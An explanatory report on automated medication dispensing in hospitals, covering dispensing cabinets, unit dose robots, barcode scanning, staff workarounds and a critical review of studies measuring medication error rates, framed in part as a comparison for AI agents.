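# Errors and workarounds in automated medication dispensing, and their lessons for AI agents

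## How hospitals dispense medicines and what was automated

Automated medication dispensing is the use of machines to store, pick, pack and check medicines, work that pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and nurses used to do by hand. In a modern hospital, doctors enter orders on a computer instead of writing them on paper. In the pharmacy, a unit dose robot may pack, label and pick single doses. On the ward, staff log in to open an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug cupboard that records what each person takes. At the bedside, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the order. Hospitals call this "closed-loop" medication management when the systems exchange data, so that nobody has to copy orders between them.

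Hospitals bought the machines to save time, control stock and prevent medication errors. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) defines a medication error as a preventable event that may cause or lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or harm to a patient. Error rates fell in many studies, but staff also found ways to bypass the machines.

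This history is a useful comparison for people who work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by acting on software or records, not only by answering. Hospitals handed much of the routine professional work of dispensing to machines and kept the professionals on as checkers. Many organisations now want roughly the same arrangement with agents, and hospitals have about forty years' experience of it. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a dispensing cabinet follows fixed rules while an agent chooses its own steps.

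### From the first cabinets to the present

In the 1970s the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) supported the unit dose, a package that holds one dose of one drug. Dispensing cabinets followed in the 1980s by most accounts, though *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) dates their use to the 1990s. Bedside barcode scanning and electronic ordering by doctors arrived in the 1990s. Interest in these systems grew after the Institute of Medicine published its report *To Err Is Human*. A 2009 federal law tied part of American hospitals' government payments to their use of electronic health records. According to ASHP, about 31% of US hospitals had such records in 2003, and 99% had them by its 2016 survey.

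Cabinets spread before electronic records did. Schneider and Scheckelhoff's 2005 *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* found cabinets in 72% of US hospitals and robots in 15%. Their 2011 survey found cabinets in 89%. For 2023, *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* (Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 86.1% of hospitals use cabinets as their main way of supplying maintenance doses, the regular doses of a continuing treatment. This is a narrower measure than whether a hospital has cabinets at all. Only 21.6% of the pharmacy directors contacted replied, so the 86.1% figure is approximate. Robots seem to have become less common. *Hospital pharmacies*, Becker's Hospital Review's digest of the same survey, reports that 6.5% of hospitals have a robot that dispenses unit doses and 2% rely mainly on one.

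British hospitals automated their pharmacies first and their wards much later. Keith Ridge, formerly England's chief pharmaceutical officer, and Ann Slee, a former NHS England adviser, wrote the foreword to *Connected Medication Management Policy Guidance* (2023), a document from the equipment maker BD. They write that pharmacy robots date from the 1990s and that a dispensary without one is now unusual, but that ward cabinets are less common. In 2011, most English hospitals still prescribed on paper on most of their medical and surgical wards, and kept medicines in bedside lockers.

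Dalby, Alazab and Chaudhry (2025), in *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators*, still describe UK cabinets as "not widespread". Their employer, a London trust with more than 900 beds, installed cabinets at two hospital sites between February 2023 and January 2024. Salivio's *Coventry trust launches linked digital medicines system* (June 2026) reported that the Coventry hospitals had connected their cabinets and pharmacy robot to the patient record. Healthcare Management's *First-of-its-kind digital medicines management system launched* describes this link as England's first, though American hospitals already had it. Leicester's hospitals chose a unit dose system with a barcode on every dose, and had it running on 11 wards with 58 planned, according to PRSB's *May 2026 A4BC Forum Meeting Summary* (2026). Other trusts may do without cabinets. The *Closed Loop Medicines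 Management blueprints*, drawn up for NHS trusts, include a version with electronic prescribing, barcode scanning and pharmacy robots but no ward cabinets.

### The order and the pharmacist's review

With paper ordering, a doctor wrote each medication order by hand and someone else copied it onto the nurses' chart or into the pharmacy's records. Bad handwriting or a copying mistake could introduce errors. With electronic ordering, the doctor fills in a structured form that offers the usual doses and frequencies, or picks a ready-made set of orders for a diagnosis. Decision-support software compares the order with the patient's record and warns of an allergy, an interaction with another drug, a duplicate, or a dose too high for a patient with weak kidneys. In England, the same software usually holds the record of doses given. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in the English health service,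 found in 2026 that most acute hospital trusts have it in at least part of their organisation.

In the American procedure Shermock and colleagues describe, a pharmacist then reviews the order before anyone supplies the drug. The pharmacist considers the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, and the drug's dose, route, frequency and duration. Inspectors who decide whether a US hospital may treat patients on federal insurance expect this review for nearly every order, with an exception when waiting could harm the patient.

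In most of Finland, pharmacists review only certain orders, such as those for high-alert drugs (drugs with which a mistake is especially likely to do serious harm), and only on weekdays, so a nurse may give a dose before a pharmacist reviews the order. In the US, software does some of the review. Schneider and colleagues report that 73.4% of US hospitals use autoverification, a function of the electronic record that approves orders meeting preset rules without a pharmacist reading each one.

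### Supply and the unit dose robot

Before automation, American pharmacies filled a cassette of unit doses for each patient and sent it to the ward, where nurses kept it in a medication cart. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) describes this as the traditional system that cabinets later replaced or supported. In much of Europe, nurses instead picked medicines from ordinary packs on a ward shelf. According to *Automated drug dispensing systems in the intensive care unit*, intensive care nurses at the University Hospital of Grenoble also restocked the shelves, checked expiry dates and searched other wards for medicines that had run out.

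A unit dose robot moves the picking of medicines into the pharmacy. Hänninen, Ahtiainen and colleagues describe its two stages in *Automated unit dose dispensing systems producing individually packaged and labelled drugs*. The robot first packs each tablet, vial, ampoule or syringe separately, with a label and a barcode but no patient's name. It then gathers the doses prescribed for one patient into a single bundle. A pharmacy can also stop after the first stage and send the separately packed doses to the ward as stock. Multi-dose machines instead put all the drugs due at one time into the same pouch.

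If a doctor changes an order after the robot has made up the patient's bundle, the old drug is still in it. Hänninen and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to dispense at least daily from an up-to-date list. They consider patient bundles a poor fit for emergency departments and intensive care, where orders change too often.

In the Helsinki doctoral thesis *Teknologian hyödyntäminen lääkkeiden jakoprosessissa sairaalassa*, Ahtiainen (2026) sorts dispensing into centralised, decentralised (ward-based) and hybrid models. A robot that assembles each patient's bundle of medicines in the pharmacy is part of a centralised model. The main machine in decentralised models is the dispensing cabinet, which leaves most of the picking to a nurse.

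### How a dispensing cabinet works

The nurse logs in with a password or fingerprint and selects the patient. If the hospital has set up the cabinet as profiled, it then shows the patient profile, which is the list of drugs a pharmacist has reviewed for that patient, and normally releases only those drugs. A non-profiled cabinet has no such list and lets the nurse take anything in stock. The *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019) from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation whose advice many hospitals follow, recommend profiled cabinets. At the London trust, nurses can also queue their patients' drugs from a computer in the corridor and collect them all in one visit.

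When a drug is not on a patient's profile, the nurse types part of its name. A search for "hyd" can bring up hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, along with hydroxyzine for itching and hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Since 2019 ISMP has recommended that cabinets require at least five letters. A search for "hydro" excludes hydralazine but still brings up the other two, and ISMP now also wants manufacturers to build smarter search. About two thirds of US hospitals still accept four letters or fewer for drugs off the profile, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

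The cabinet then unlocks a drawer. A matrix drawer is an open tray divided into compartments, so the nurse can reach every drug in it and has to pick the right one. Other drawers have pockets with locked lids, so the nurse can reach only the selected drug. Hospitals generally use these drawers for controlled drugs such as opioids, which staff sometimes steal. In the American survey *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, at least 90% of respondents kept controlled drugs out of matrix drawers. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* (Metsämuuronen, Kokki and colleagues, 2020) describes the process at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland, where a light guides the nurse to the product and the nurse scans each package on taking it out.

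Every recorded removal lowers the stock count and every refill raises it. The count is accurate only if those records are, so if a nurse takes two vials and records one, the screen shows one more vial than the cabinet holds. Many cabinets therefore require a "blind count" for controlled drugs. Canadian Prescriber's Letter's *Automated Dispensing Cabinets and Devices* explains that the user counts what is in the pocket and types the number without first seeing the system's figure. If users only had to confirm a displayed figure, they could press the button without counting.

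Pharmacy technicians usually restock the cabinets. Software orders new stock automatically, and at the London trust this ended the "top-up" round, in which a member of staff visited the ward and counted the stock in the cupboard. The technician puts each drug in its assigned compartment, scanning the barcode where the cabinet allows it, and enters the earliest expiry date in the batch. Placing the drugs deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a drug in the wrong compartment stays there for every nurse who opens the drawer afterwards.

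A cabinet override lets a nurse take a drug from the cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, for patients who cannot wait. ISMP tells hospitals to require an order even for an override, though it may be given verbally or by telephone. It also advises them to limit the override list to a short set of drugs that patients may need urgently, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs and relief for acute pain. Taking a drug from a non-profiled cabinet looks similar but is not an override, because the cabinet has no reviewed orders for the nurse to bypass. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* makes this distinction, which is needed to compare override counts between wards.

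### Preparation, the bedside and the record

Some drugs must be prepared before a patient can receive them. Nurses once mixed many infusions on the ward, but American hospitals now do most of this in the pharmacy's sterile rooms. Staff there scan the drug and the fluid to check them against the order, and some sites also photograph the steps or weigh the finished product. Nurses still draw up injections themselves. In Helsinki, robots prepare cancer drugs, while nurses and pharmacists on the wards prepare much of the rest.

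Before giving a drug, nurses used to compare the patient's wristband, the drug label and the paper chart by eye. With bedside barcode scanning, the nurse scans the wristband and the drug, and software checks the patient, drug, dose, time and route against the order and shows an alert if any of them differ. With some infusion pumps, another scan loads the ordered settings into the pump. Scanning also documents the dose in the electronic record as the nurse gives it. Managers can use the same data to see how often each ward or nurse scans.

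In a scan override, a nurse records a dose as given without a confirming barcode scan, for instance because the label is torn. This happens at the bedside, and it can happen even when the dose was properly removed from the cabinet.

The packaging determines how much a scan can verify. American nurses generally scan each single dose. In Helsinki, unit doses were not yet available in 2023, so nurses scanned the outer box, which confirmed the product but not the number of tablets in the cup. A scan also cannot catch a bad order. If a doctor orders twice the proper dose and nobody notices, the software will confirm the double dose as correct. This is why Shermock and colleagues call the pharmacist's earlier review crucial.

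### Checks, workarounds and automation bias

Human checks remain alongside the machines. In a double check, a second person confirms the drug, dose or patient before a nurse gives the drug. Hospitals keep double checks for some high-alert drugs, and Helsinki also uses them when a product has no barcode. Pharmacies use a similar check when restocking cabinets that cannot scan.

A workaround is an informal practice that gets the work done by departing from the procedure the system's designers intended. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reports that some nurses took drugs no pharmacist had reviewed by using the cabinet's "inventory" function, which opens the drawer so that stock can be counted. Routinely using an override to save time is also a workaround, but using one in an emergency is not, because the designers provided for it.

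Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. The same Pennsylvania article describes an intensive care unit where staff mixed up diazepam, a sedative, and diltiazem, a heart drug, three times. The hospital concluded that once a nurse had chosen the wrong name from the list, the opening drawer seemed to confirm the choice, and nobody read the label. The cabinet had worked as built, but it had no patient profile to check the choice against.

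### What counts as an error

Researchers classify errors by where they occur. A dispensing error is a mismatch between the order and what the pharmacy or cabinet supplies. An administration error is a mismatch between the order and what the patient is given. Either can happen without the other. In another Pennsylvania report, a nurse opened the drawer for one painkiller, found a different one inside, and located the right drug in the next compartment. This was a dispensing error but not an administration error. A nurse who takes the right drug from the cabinet and gives it to the wrong patient makes only an administration error. The doubled order that everyone carries out faithfully is a prescribing error, because the drugs supplied and given match the order.

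To compare wards of different sizes, researchers use a rate:

error rate (%) = errors ÷ opportunities for error × 100

For administration, the opportunities for error are normally the doses nurses gave plus the doses they omitted. If an observer sees nurses give 190 doses and omit 10, there are 200 opportunities. If 6 of the doses given did not match the order, those 6 and the 10 omissions make 16 errors, a rate of 8%. For a robot, the opportunities are the doses it picks.

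The measured error rate depends on what researchers count as an error. Some count only clinical errors, such as a missed dose or a wrong drug. Others also count procedural errors, such as failing to check the patient's identity. If an observer found clinical errors in 16 of 200 doses, the ward's error rate would be 8%. If nurses had also skipped the wristband check on 20 otherwise correct doses, counting those would raise the rate to 18%, even though the patients received the same drugs.

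## Error rates measured by direct observation

Most of the stronger evidence on dispensing machines comes from studies in which researchers watched nurses and recorded the drugs they gave, either before and after a hospital installed the machines or on wards with and without them. Error rates were lower with the machines in nearly all of these studies, but the size of the difference varied widely, and it is often hard to tell how much of it the machines caused.

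### How observers count errors

An observer, usually a pharmacist or a trained student, follows a nurse through a medication round and notes the details of every drug given. Someone then compares the notes with the doctors' orders and counts the mismatches as errors. *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* (Cousein, Mareville and colleagues, 2014) used this method in Valenciennes, France. Many tablets there were already out of their boxes, so the observers noted each tablet's colour and shape and later matched it to a packaged one.

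Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, describe the procedure at a university hospital in Rotterdam. One pharmacist and seven students trained for several days. They told the nurses that they were studying the medication process, without mentioning that they were counting errors (disguised observation). Two pharmacists independently compared the first 200 forms with the orders. Their agreement on whether a dose contained an error was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but it means that reviewers in these studies can disagree about whether some doses contain errors.

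Observers cannot let a nurse give a dangerous dose. In Rotterdam they had instructions to intervene if they saw a wrong patient, a wrong drug or a dose at least 20% off, and they did so six times before the machines were introduced and once afterwards. Cottney (2014), in *Improving the safety and efficiency of nurse medication rounds*, included the errors that observers stopped in the error count, which makes sense because normally no observer would have been there to stop them.

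Observation finds far more errors than hospitals' reporting systems do. A nurse who gives the wrong tablet without realising cannot report it. Even when staff notice an error, many don't report it because they are short of time, fear punishment or see no benefit in reporting, according to the US National Academies. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at two Australian hospitals and found clinical errors in 27.4% of administrations. Staff had reported none of them, according to Macquarie University. The *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covers 28 such comparisons, in which observation found the most problems and incident reports the fewest.

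Observers miss errors too. Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared observation, chart review and incident reports on the same 2,556 doses, which contained 457 errors. Observation caught 71% of the 35 errors that could have mattered clinically. It cost nearly eight times as much per dose as chart review, which is probably one reason most studies cover a few weeks on a few wards.

The starting error rates in the studies below run from about 2% to 37%, largely because researchers counted different things. Researchers in Rotterdam ignored doses given at the wrong time but counted injections given too fast, while those in Valenciennes did the reverse. The Valenciennes rate before automation was 10.6%, but it would have been 49% if they had counted as an error every drug that nobody could identify at the bedside because it had lost its packaging. Even among psychiatric hospitals, the figures range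 from 3% in *Medication-administration errors in an urban mental health hospital* to 8.9% on the ward that Cottney studied. Comparing the change within each study is therefore safer than comparing the rates themselves.

### Studies of cabinets

Cottney nearly isolated the effect of a cabinet, on a 21-bed acute psychiatric ward in East London that kept its handwritten charts and had no barcode scanning. Pharmacists observed 60 medication rounds over three weeks. The ward then replaced its drug trolley and cupboards with a cabinet, and two months later the same pharmacists observed another 60 rounds. They counted 138 errors in 1,542 opportunities for error before the change (8.9%) and 137 in 1,895 after it (7.2%).

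The p-value for this difference was 0.065, meaning that if the cabinet had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance six or seven times in a hundred. Researchers usually want fewer than five. The fall was also entirely in errors too trivial to affect a patient, and the rate of all other errors was 5.4% both times. Nurses did get faster, from 2.94 to 2.37 minutes per dose, which would save the ward about an hour of nursing time a day.

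Cabinets did better in intensive care, in a study with a stronger design. Chapuis and colleagues (2010), in *Automated drug dispensing system reduces medication errors in an intensive care setting*, observed two units of the same French hospital for two months, then chose one at random to receive the cabinets and kept the other as a control. The error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.5% in the automated unit and from 19.3% to 18.6% in the control unit, so the cabinets may account for about 6 percentage points of the drop.

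The researchers found a significant fall in preparation errors. Errors that caused harm did not become less common, but the researchers observed only 1,476 medications in total, so there may have been too few harmful errors to reveal a change.

Fanning, Jones and Manias (2016), in *Impact of automated dispensing cabinets on medication selection and preparation error rates*, studied only how nurses selected and prepared drugs, not what patients received. They observed 2,087 selections and preparations in the emergency department of a 377-bed Australian teaching hospital. The error rate fell 65%, from 1.96% before the cabinets to 0.69% after (p = 0.017). But these rates represent at most about 40 errors in total, all of them minor. The cabinets also arrived with a new emergency department, so the nurses' surroundings changed at the same time. Fanning and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital's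 pharmacy department funded the work.

*Impact of automated dispensing cabinets on dispensing errors* (Jumeau and colleagues, 2021) reports the lowest rate on cabinet wards outside the emergency department. Using disguised observation, the researchers watched 132 nurses at a large teaching hospital fill 570 pillboxes, with 2,924 opportunities for error. The dispensing error rate was 5.0% on eight wards with traditional stock and 1.0% on eight wards with cabinets. These rates come from different wards, so they don't show that errors fell after cabinets were introduced.

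The two groups of wards also differed in other ways. The cabinets stood in a dedicated room and were linked to electronic ordering, and nurses there were interrupted 3.2 times an hour, compared with 5.7 in the other group. Some of the 16 wards had also joined a management project meant to free up time for patients. Wards in the project had an error rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.4% for the others. Both comparisons use the same 16 wards, so the project or the quieter room may explain part of the lower error rate on the wards with cabinets.

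### Robots, cabinets and scanning together

In Valenciennes, a 40-bed geriatric unit changed almost every step of its medication process at once. Previously, doctors wrote orders on paper, and nurses copied them out and picked the drugs from ward stock. Under the new system, doctors ordered electronically, a pharmacist checked the orders, a unit dose robot prepared each patient's drugs, and a cabinet supplied what nurses needed when the robot was not running.

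Observers found 74 errors in 615 opportunities before the change and 41 in 783 after it. The same nurses and patients appear many times in such data, so Cousein and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this. It gave error rates of 10.6% before (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 13.9) and 5.0% after (3.5 to 6.9). The confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But there was no control ward, and about a year and a half separated the two rounds of observation.

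Two Danish studies had controls. In one of them, *An automated medication system reduces errors in the medication administration process*, Risør, Lisby and Sørensen followed two haematology wards, one of which received automated dispensing, an extra prescription check and barcode scanning. The share of doses with an error fell from 35% to 17% on that ward, and from 37% to 35% on the control ward. These rates are high because they include procedural errors, such as not checking the patient's identity.

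The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.63). This means that the odds of an error on the automated ward, the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one, fell to 43% of what they would have been if that ward had followed the control ward's trend. The equivalent reduction in the error rate is a little under half.

Risør and colleagues report a 94% reduction in clinical errors alone, but most of that comes from an increase in errors on the control ward. Clinical errors fell from 4% to 2% on the automated ward and rose from 2% to 12% on the control ward, where nurses left out many more doses than before. The researchers suspect that doctors had failed to delete old orders and that nurses were sensibly ignoring them. Without the omissions, the error rate fell from 3% to 2% on the automated ward and rose from 2% to 3% on the control ward.

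The second study, *Complex automated medication systems reduce medication administration errors* (Risør, Lisby and Sørensen, 2018), compared two acute medical units. One received a cabinet, unit doses and barcode scanning, and its odds ratio for errors was 0.53 (0.27 to 0.90) against the control unit. *Automated dispensing cabinets and their impact* (Jeffrey, Dalby and colleagues, 2024) gives the underlying rates. Errors in the automated unit fell from 15% to 6%, an apparent reduction of 60%. The control matters because errors also fell in the unit without the machines, from 9% to 6%.

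The two units therefore ended with similar error rates, but the automated unit had started with a higher one. An unusually high error rate tends to fall whatever anyone does, which may explain some of the apparent benefit. The automated unit later switched to unit doses and scanning without the cabinet. Its error rate was then 9%, compared with 7% in the control unit, and the researchers found no significant difference in overall errors between the systems with and without a cabinet.

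### The Rotterdam figures worked through

The Rotterdam hospital introduced a unit dose robot together with bedside barcode scanning. Jessurun and colleagues observed six wards in the winter of 2018–19 and again in the autumn of 2020. The share of administrations with at least one error fell from 19.5% (291 of 1,490) before the change to 15.8% (258 of 1,630) afterwards.

19.5% − 15.8% = 3.7 percentage points

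1 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 27

About 195 in every 1,000 administrations contained an error under the old system, and about 158 still did under the new one. This is a relative fall of 19%, or about one fewer administration with an error in every 27.

The figure of 27 is quite uncertain. Treating every administration as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 1.0 to 6.4 percentage points, or from one error avoided in 98 administrations to one in 16. But administrations are not independent, because one nurse gives many doses. When the researchers allowed for this, the odds ratio was 0.76, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.04. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and the interval includes 1, so the system may have made no difference.

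The result became statistically significant, at 0.70 (0.51 to 0.96), only after they also adjusted for the ward, the time of day and the form of the drug. They had good reason to adjust because the mix of observations had changed. Lung patients, for example, accounted for 25% of administrations in the first round and 17% in the second. Still, the result is less secure because it depends on the adjustment. The 0.70 also does not mean 30% fewer errors.

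Potentially harmful errors fell much more, from 44 (3.0% of administrations) to 5 (0.3%). This may well matter more than the overall rate, although two of the researchers rated severity themselves. In Valenciennes, doctors rated the errors without knowing which period they came from. The total number of errors fell there, but the share that called for treatment or another intervention changed little, from 12.2% to 10.7%.

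Nurses in Rotterdam scanned only 56% of the drugs and 14% of the wristbands. The error rate was 13.0% for scanned drugs and 19.5% for unscanned ones, and all five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. This comparison overstates the benefit of scanning, because a nurse who forgets a dose has nothing to scan. Of the 33 omitted doses, 30 were in the unscanned group. Without omissions, the error rates are roughly 13% for scanned drugs and 16% for unscanned ones. Nurses may also skip the scan more often when they are rushed or the drug is awkward to handle, and either could itself cause errors.

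### Which errors fell and which stayed

The machines reduced errors in choosing and counting drugs more than other errors. In Valenciennes, wrong-drug errors fell from 18 to 1 and wrong doses from 15 to 4. In Rotterdam, wrong doses fell from 3.8% of administrations to 2.1%. The decrease was probably not larger because the scanning software checked the product and its strength but not the number of tablets. Nurses there complained about this, particularly with half tablets.

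Nurses' handling errors, such as not shaking a suspension or using the wrong infusion fluid, hardly changed in Rotterdam, going from 3.8% to 3.6%. Errors of giving drugs too fast rose from 3.4% to 5.1%. A robot that packs the right vial doesn't affect how quickly a nurse injects it. More surprisingly, the rate of patients receiving drugs that nobody had ordered for them also hardly changed, going from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of these cases involved unscanned drugs.

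The rate of omitted doses fell more in Rotterdam, from 4.6% to 2.0%, than in Valenciennes, where it fell from about 5.5% to 4.1%. The number of omissions in Valenciennes fell only from 34 to 32, but observers watched more doses in the second period. Omissions then made up 32 of the 41 remaining errors there.

Cousein and colleagues attribute some of these omissions to the robot's schedule. It ran five days a week and processed admissions until 4 p.m. If a doctor placed a new order after the pharmacy had prepared the patient's drugs, the nurse was supposed to get the drug from the cabinet or contact the pharmacy, but nurses did not always do this. Automation had removed most picking errors, but doses could still be missed when an order changed late. The hospital later extended the robot's hours to six days a week and until 6 p.m.

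### Omitted and delayed doses

A missed dose may be harmless or fatal. Jeffrey and colleagues cite a study of ten years of incident reports from England and Wales in which 229 medication administration errors ended in death. Omitted medicines were the largest category, accounting for 72 of them. Cabinets may prevent some missed doses because they order new stock before it runs out, but better stock control cannot help when a patient is vomiting, refuses the drug or is away from the ward.

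Jeffrey and colleagues found nine studies that measured omitted or missing doses. Most reported an improvement, but only two recorded whether a dose was missing because the drug was unavailable. One was Franklin and colleagues' 2007 study of a London surgical ward that introduced electronic prescribing, cabinets and barcode scanning together. The overall administration error rate fell from 8.6% to 4.4%, and omissions for reasons other than lack of stock fell from 2.6% to 0.9%. Omissions for lack of stock, which automatic reordering should prevent, went from 1.6% (26 of 1,644 opportunities) to 2.1% (25 of 1,178).

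The other study, by Martin and colleagues in Adelaide, was published in 2000. Missed doses fell from 13% to 12% of doses given, and the share of them due to unavailable drugs fell from 29% to 24%. Together, these figures imply that doses missed because a drug was unavailable fell from roughly 3.8% to 2.9% of doses given. Neither study tested whether its change in these omissions could be due to chance.

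The remaining studies are harder to interpret. Borel and Rascati observed nurses at a Dallas hospital before and after it moved more of its drugs into the cabinets, and omissions fell from 36 to 10. They suggest that the screen may have reminded nurses to give doses, since it showed them every drug the patient was due. A San Francisco hospital reported that missing doses on its surgical unit fell from 13.8 to 3.3 a day, but the count came from paperwork sent to the pharmacy, and the researchers did not define a missing dose. In three French intensive care units, cases of missing medicines fell from 84 to 37 a month, but no one recorded whether patients went without a dose.

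None of the nine studies measured delay. This is a serious gap, because with some drugs a late dose can do as much damage as a missed one. In sepsis, for instance, the risk of death rises with each hour the patient waits for antibiotics. The studies would not have recorded the benefit if a cabinet saved a nurse a twenty-minute trip to another ward for an antibiotic, or the harm if nurses had to queue at the cabinet.

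### How much of the fall the machines caused

Of the studies described here, only the French intensive care study and the two Danish studies followed a control ward over the same period, and each compared just one automated ward with one control. A new ward manager or a run of difficult patients on either ward could therefore look like an effect of the machines, however many doses the observers watched. Chapuis and colleagues chose the automated ward at random, which at least prevented managers from picking the more enthusiastic ward. In the Danish haematology study, the department's managers chose the ward, and the researchers do not know why they chose it.

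Most of the larger improvements also came from several changes made together. Hänninen and colleagues conclude from their review of unit dose robots that the robot's effect on administration errors cannot be separated from that of the electronic orders, prescription checks and scanning around it. The effect of cabinets is a little easier to isolate, because the wards in the East London and French intensive care studies introduced little else with them. One study found no meaningful change in errors that could affect patients, and the other found a fall of about 6 percentage points. Cottney expected better results from a cabinet linked to electronic prescribing and scanning, which is plausible because a cabinet without a link to the orders cannot detect that a nurse has misread a handwritten chart.

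Being watched may change how nurses work. If it makes them more careful to the same degree in both periods, the measured error rates will be too low, but the difference between them may still be about right. Bias from the observers' expectations is harder to prevent, because observers can see whether the ward has a cabinet. Risør and colleagues acknowledge that their observers were pharmacy staff who might have wanted the technology to succeed. The nurses also knew what the study was for. Disguising the purpose, as in Rotterdam, helps limit changes in the nurses' behaviour but doesn't address the observers' bias.

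The timing of the follow-up observations also matters. Cottney observed again after only two months, when nurses may still have been learning to use the cabinet. The second round in Rotterdam took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the researchers knew of no other major change in how the wards gave medicines.

These weaknesses affect the size of the benefit more than its direction. Observer bias is unlikely to have removed 17 of 18 wrong-drug errors in Valenciennes while leaving the number of omissions almost unchanged, whereas a robot that picks drugs from electronic orders would do roughly that. But the evidence does not support a single percentage reduction that another hospital could expect.

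### What the systematic reviews conclude

The most recent review, *Automated dispensing cabinets and nurse-related medication errors in inpatient settings* (Osman, Isleem and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 studies published between 2008 and 2025, including some based on interviews. Cabinets were generally associated with fewer errors, particularly omissions and wrong drugs or doses, but the size of the reduction varied widely and some hospitals only maintained an already low rate. The reviewers consider the evidence limited because most studies were observational and defined errors differently.

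Hänninen and colleagues found only eight studies of unit dose robots that met their criteria, and graded five as moderate in quality, one as low and two as very low. The three studies that measured administration errors all reported a reduction. Two others measured the robots' dispensing errors and found rates of at most 0.5%, but neither measured the error rate for the same work done by hand. Jung and colleagues, who reviewed 54 papers on cabinets, warn that differences in wards, workflows and other technology make it hard to generalise.

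Tsao and colleagues, in an earlier review cited by Risør and colleagues, concluded that ward-based dispensing machines had limited potential to reduce errors and that results depended heavily on the institution. Jeffrey and colleagues are more positive about omitted doses, but they rated all nine of the studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias from baseline differences. That seems generous, since most of the studies had no control ward. The reviews also draw on some of the same studies. Both Danish studies, for example, appear in the reviews by Hänninen and by Jeffrey, so the agreement between those two reviews is weaker confirmation than it looks.

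## Error rates taken from incident reports

Some studies of dispensing machines counted the errors that hospital staff reported before and after the machines arrived, rather than using observers. This method costs far less than observation and can cover years instead of weeks. But the number of reports depends on how many errors staff notice and write down as well as how many they make, and they write down very few.

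### How an error gets into the count

In a voluntary reporting system, staff who learn of an error fill in a form, and a safety committee or researcher later counts the forms. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) describes the English national system. Its form asks for the date, place and type of incident, mostly through drop-down menus, and has a space to explain what happened. The person reporting also judges the harm, from none to death.

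Many errors go unreported because nobody notices them, or staff lack the time or fear punishment or prosecution. In an interview for *Nurses’ perceptions of patient safety culture*, a nurse recalled a colleague who gave a patient three 1 ml ampoules of morphine instead of 0.3 ml, ten times the intended dose. The colleague told the doctor, but neither filed a report.

In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues measured how many medication errors staff noticed and reported at two Australian children's hospitals. An audit of patient records found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of them (26%) and reported 25 (1.1%), or about one in 23 of those they noticed. Observers also watched nurses give 5,137 doses and recorded 2,883 clinical administration errors. None of these had an incident report, although 144 were associated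 with actual harm to a child.

*What are incident reports telling us?*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, found similar results in two Sydney teaching hospitals. Staff missed 78% of clinically important prescribing errors and reported 1.3%.

Making reports compulsory helps only partly. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had no record of half the events in their reporting or surveillance systems, often because staff did not think of them as harm. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had reported five of 15 events that they had recorded and were obliged to report to federal or state authorities.

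### Four studies that counted reports

*Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* (Tu, Shan and colleagues, 2023) covers 116 intensive care beds at a hospital in southern Taiwan that installed seven cabinets in June 2020. It compares incident reports, mostly by nurses, from the six months before and the six months after the installation. Reported dispensing errors fell from 8 (3.87 per 100,000 dispensations) to 0 (p = 0.003), though the researchers had to estimate the number of dispensations in the second period. Reported administration errors went from 17 to 22, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.43).

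The cabinets may not be the only reason for the fall to zero. They held 253 of the 760 drugs that doctors prescribed on these units. Four of the eight earlier dispensing errors involved drugs the cabinets never held, and errors with those drugs disappeared from the reports too. Tu and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that pharmacists made fewer mistakes because they had much less to pick by hand.

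But the cabinets also changed who could notice a mistake. A nurse who receives the wrong drug from the pharmacy can report the pharmacy's error, but if the nurse picks the wrong drug from a cabinet, there may be nobody else to notice. If somebody does, the hospital may well record it as an administration error instead. The published figures don't show whether this happened. Reported administration errors fell from 9 to 5 for the drugs in the cabinets and rose from 8 to 17 for the others, and Tu and colleagues don't explain either change.

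Wang, Tsan and Chen (2021), in *Implementation of an Automated Dispensing Cabinet System*, counted reports from three units of a Taipei hospital for a year before and a year after the cabinets were installed. The total fell from 12 to 8, but the change was not statistically significant. Reports of dispensing errors fell from 6 to 1 on one ward and rose from 1 to 3 on another. With so few reports, two or three more from a conscientious nurse could have reversed the result for a ward.

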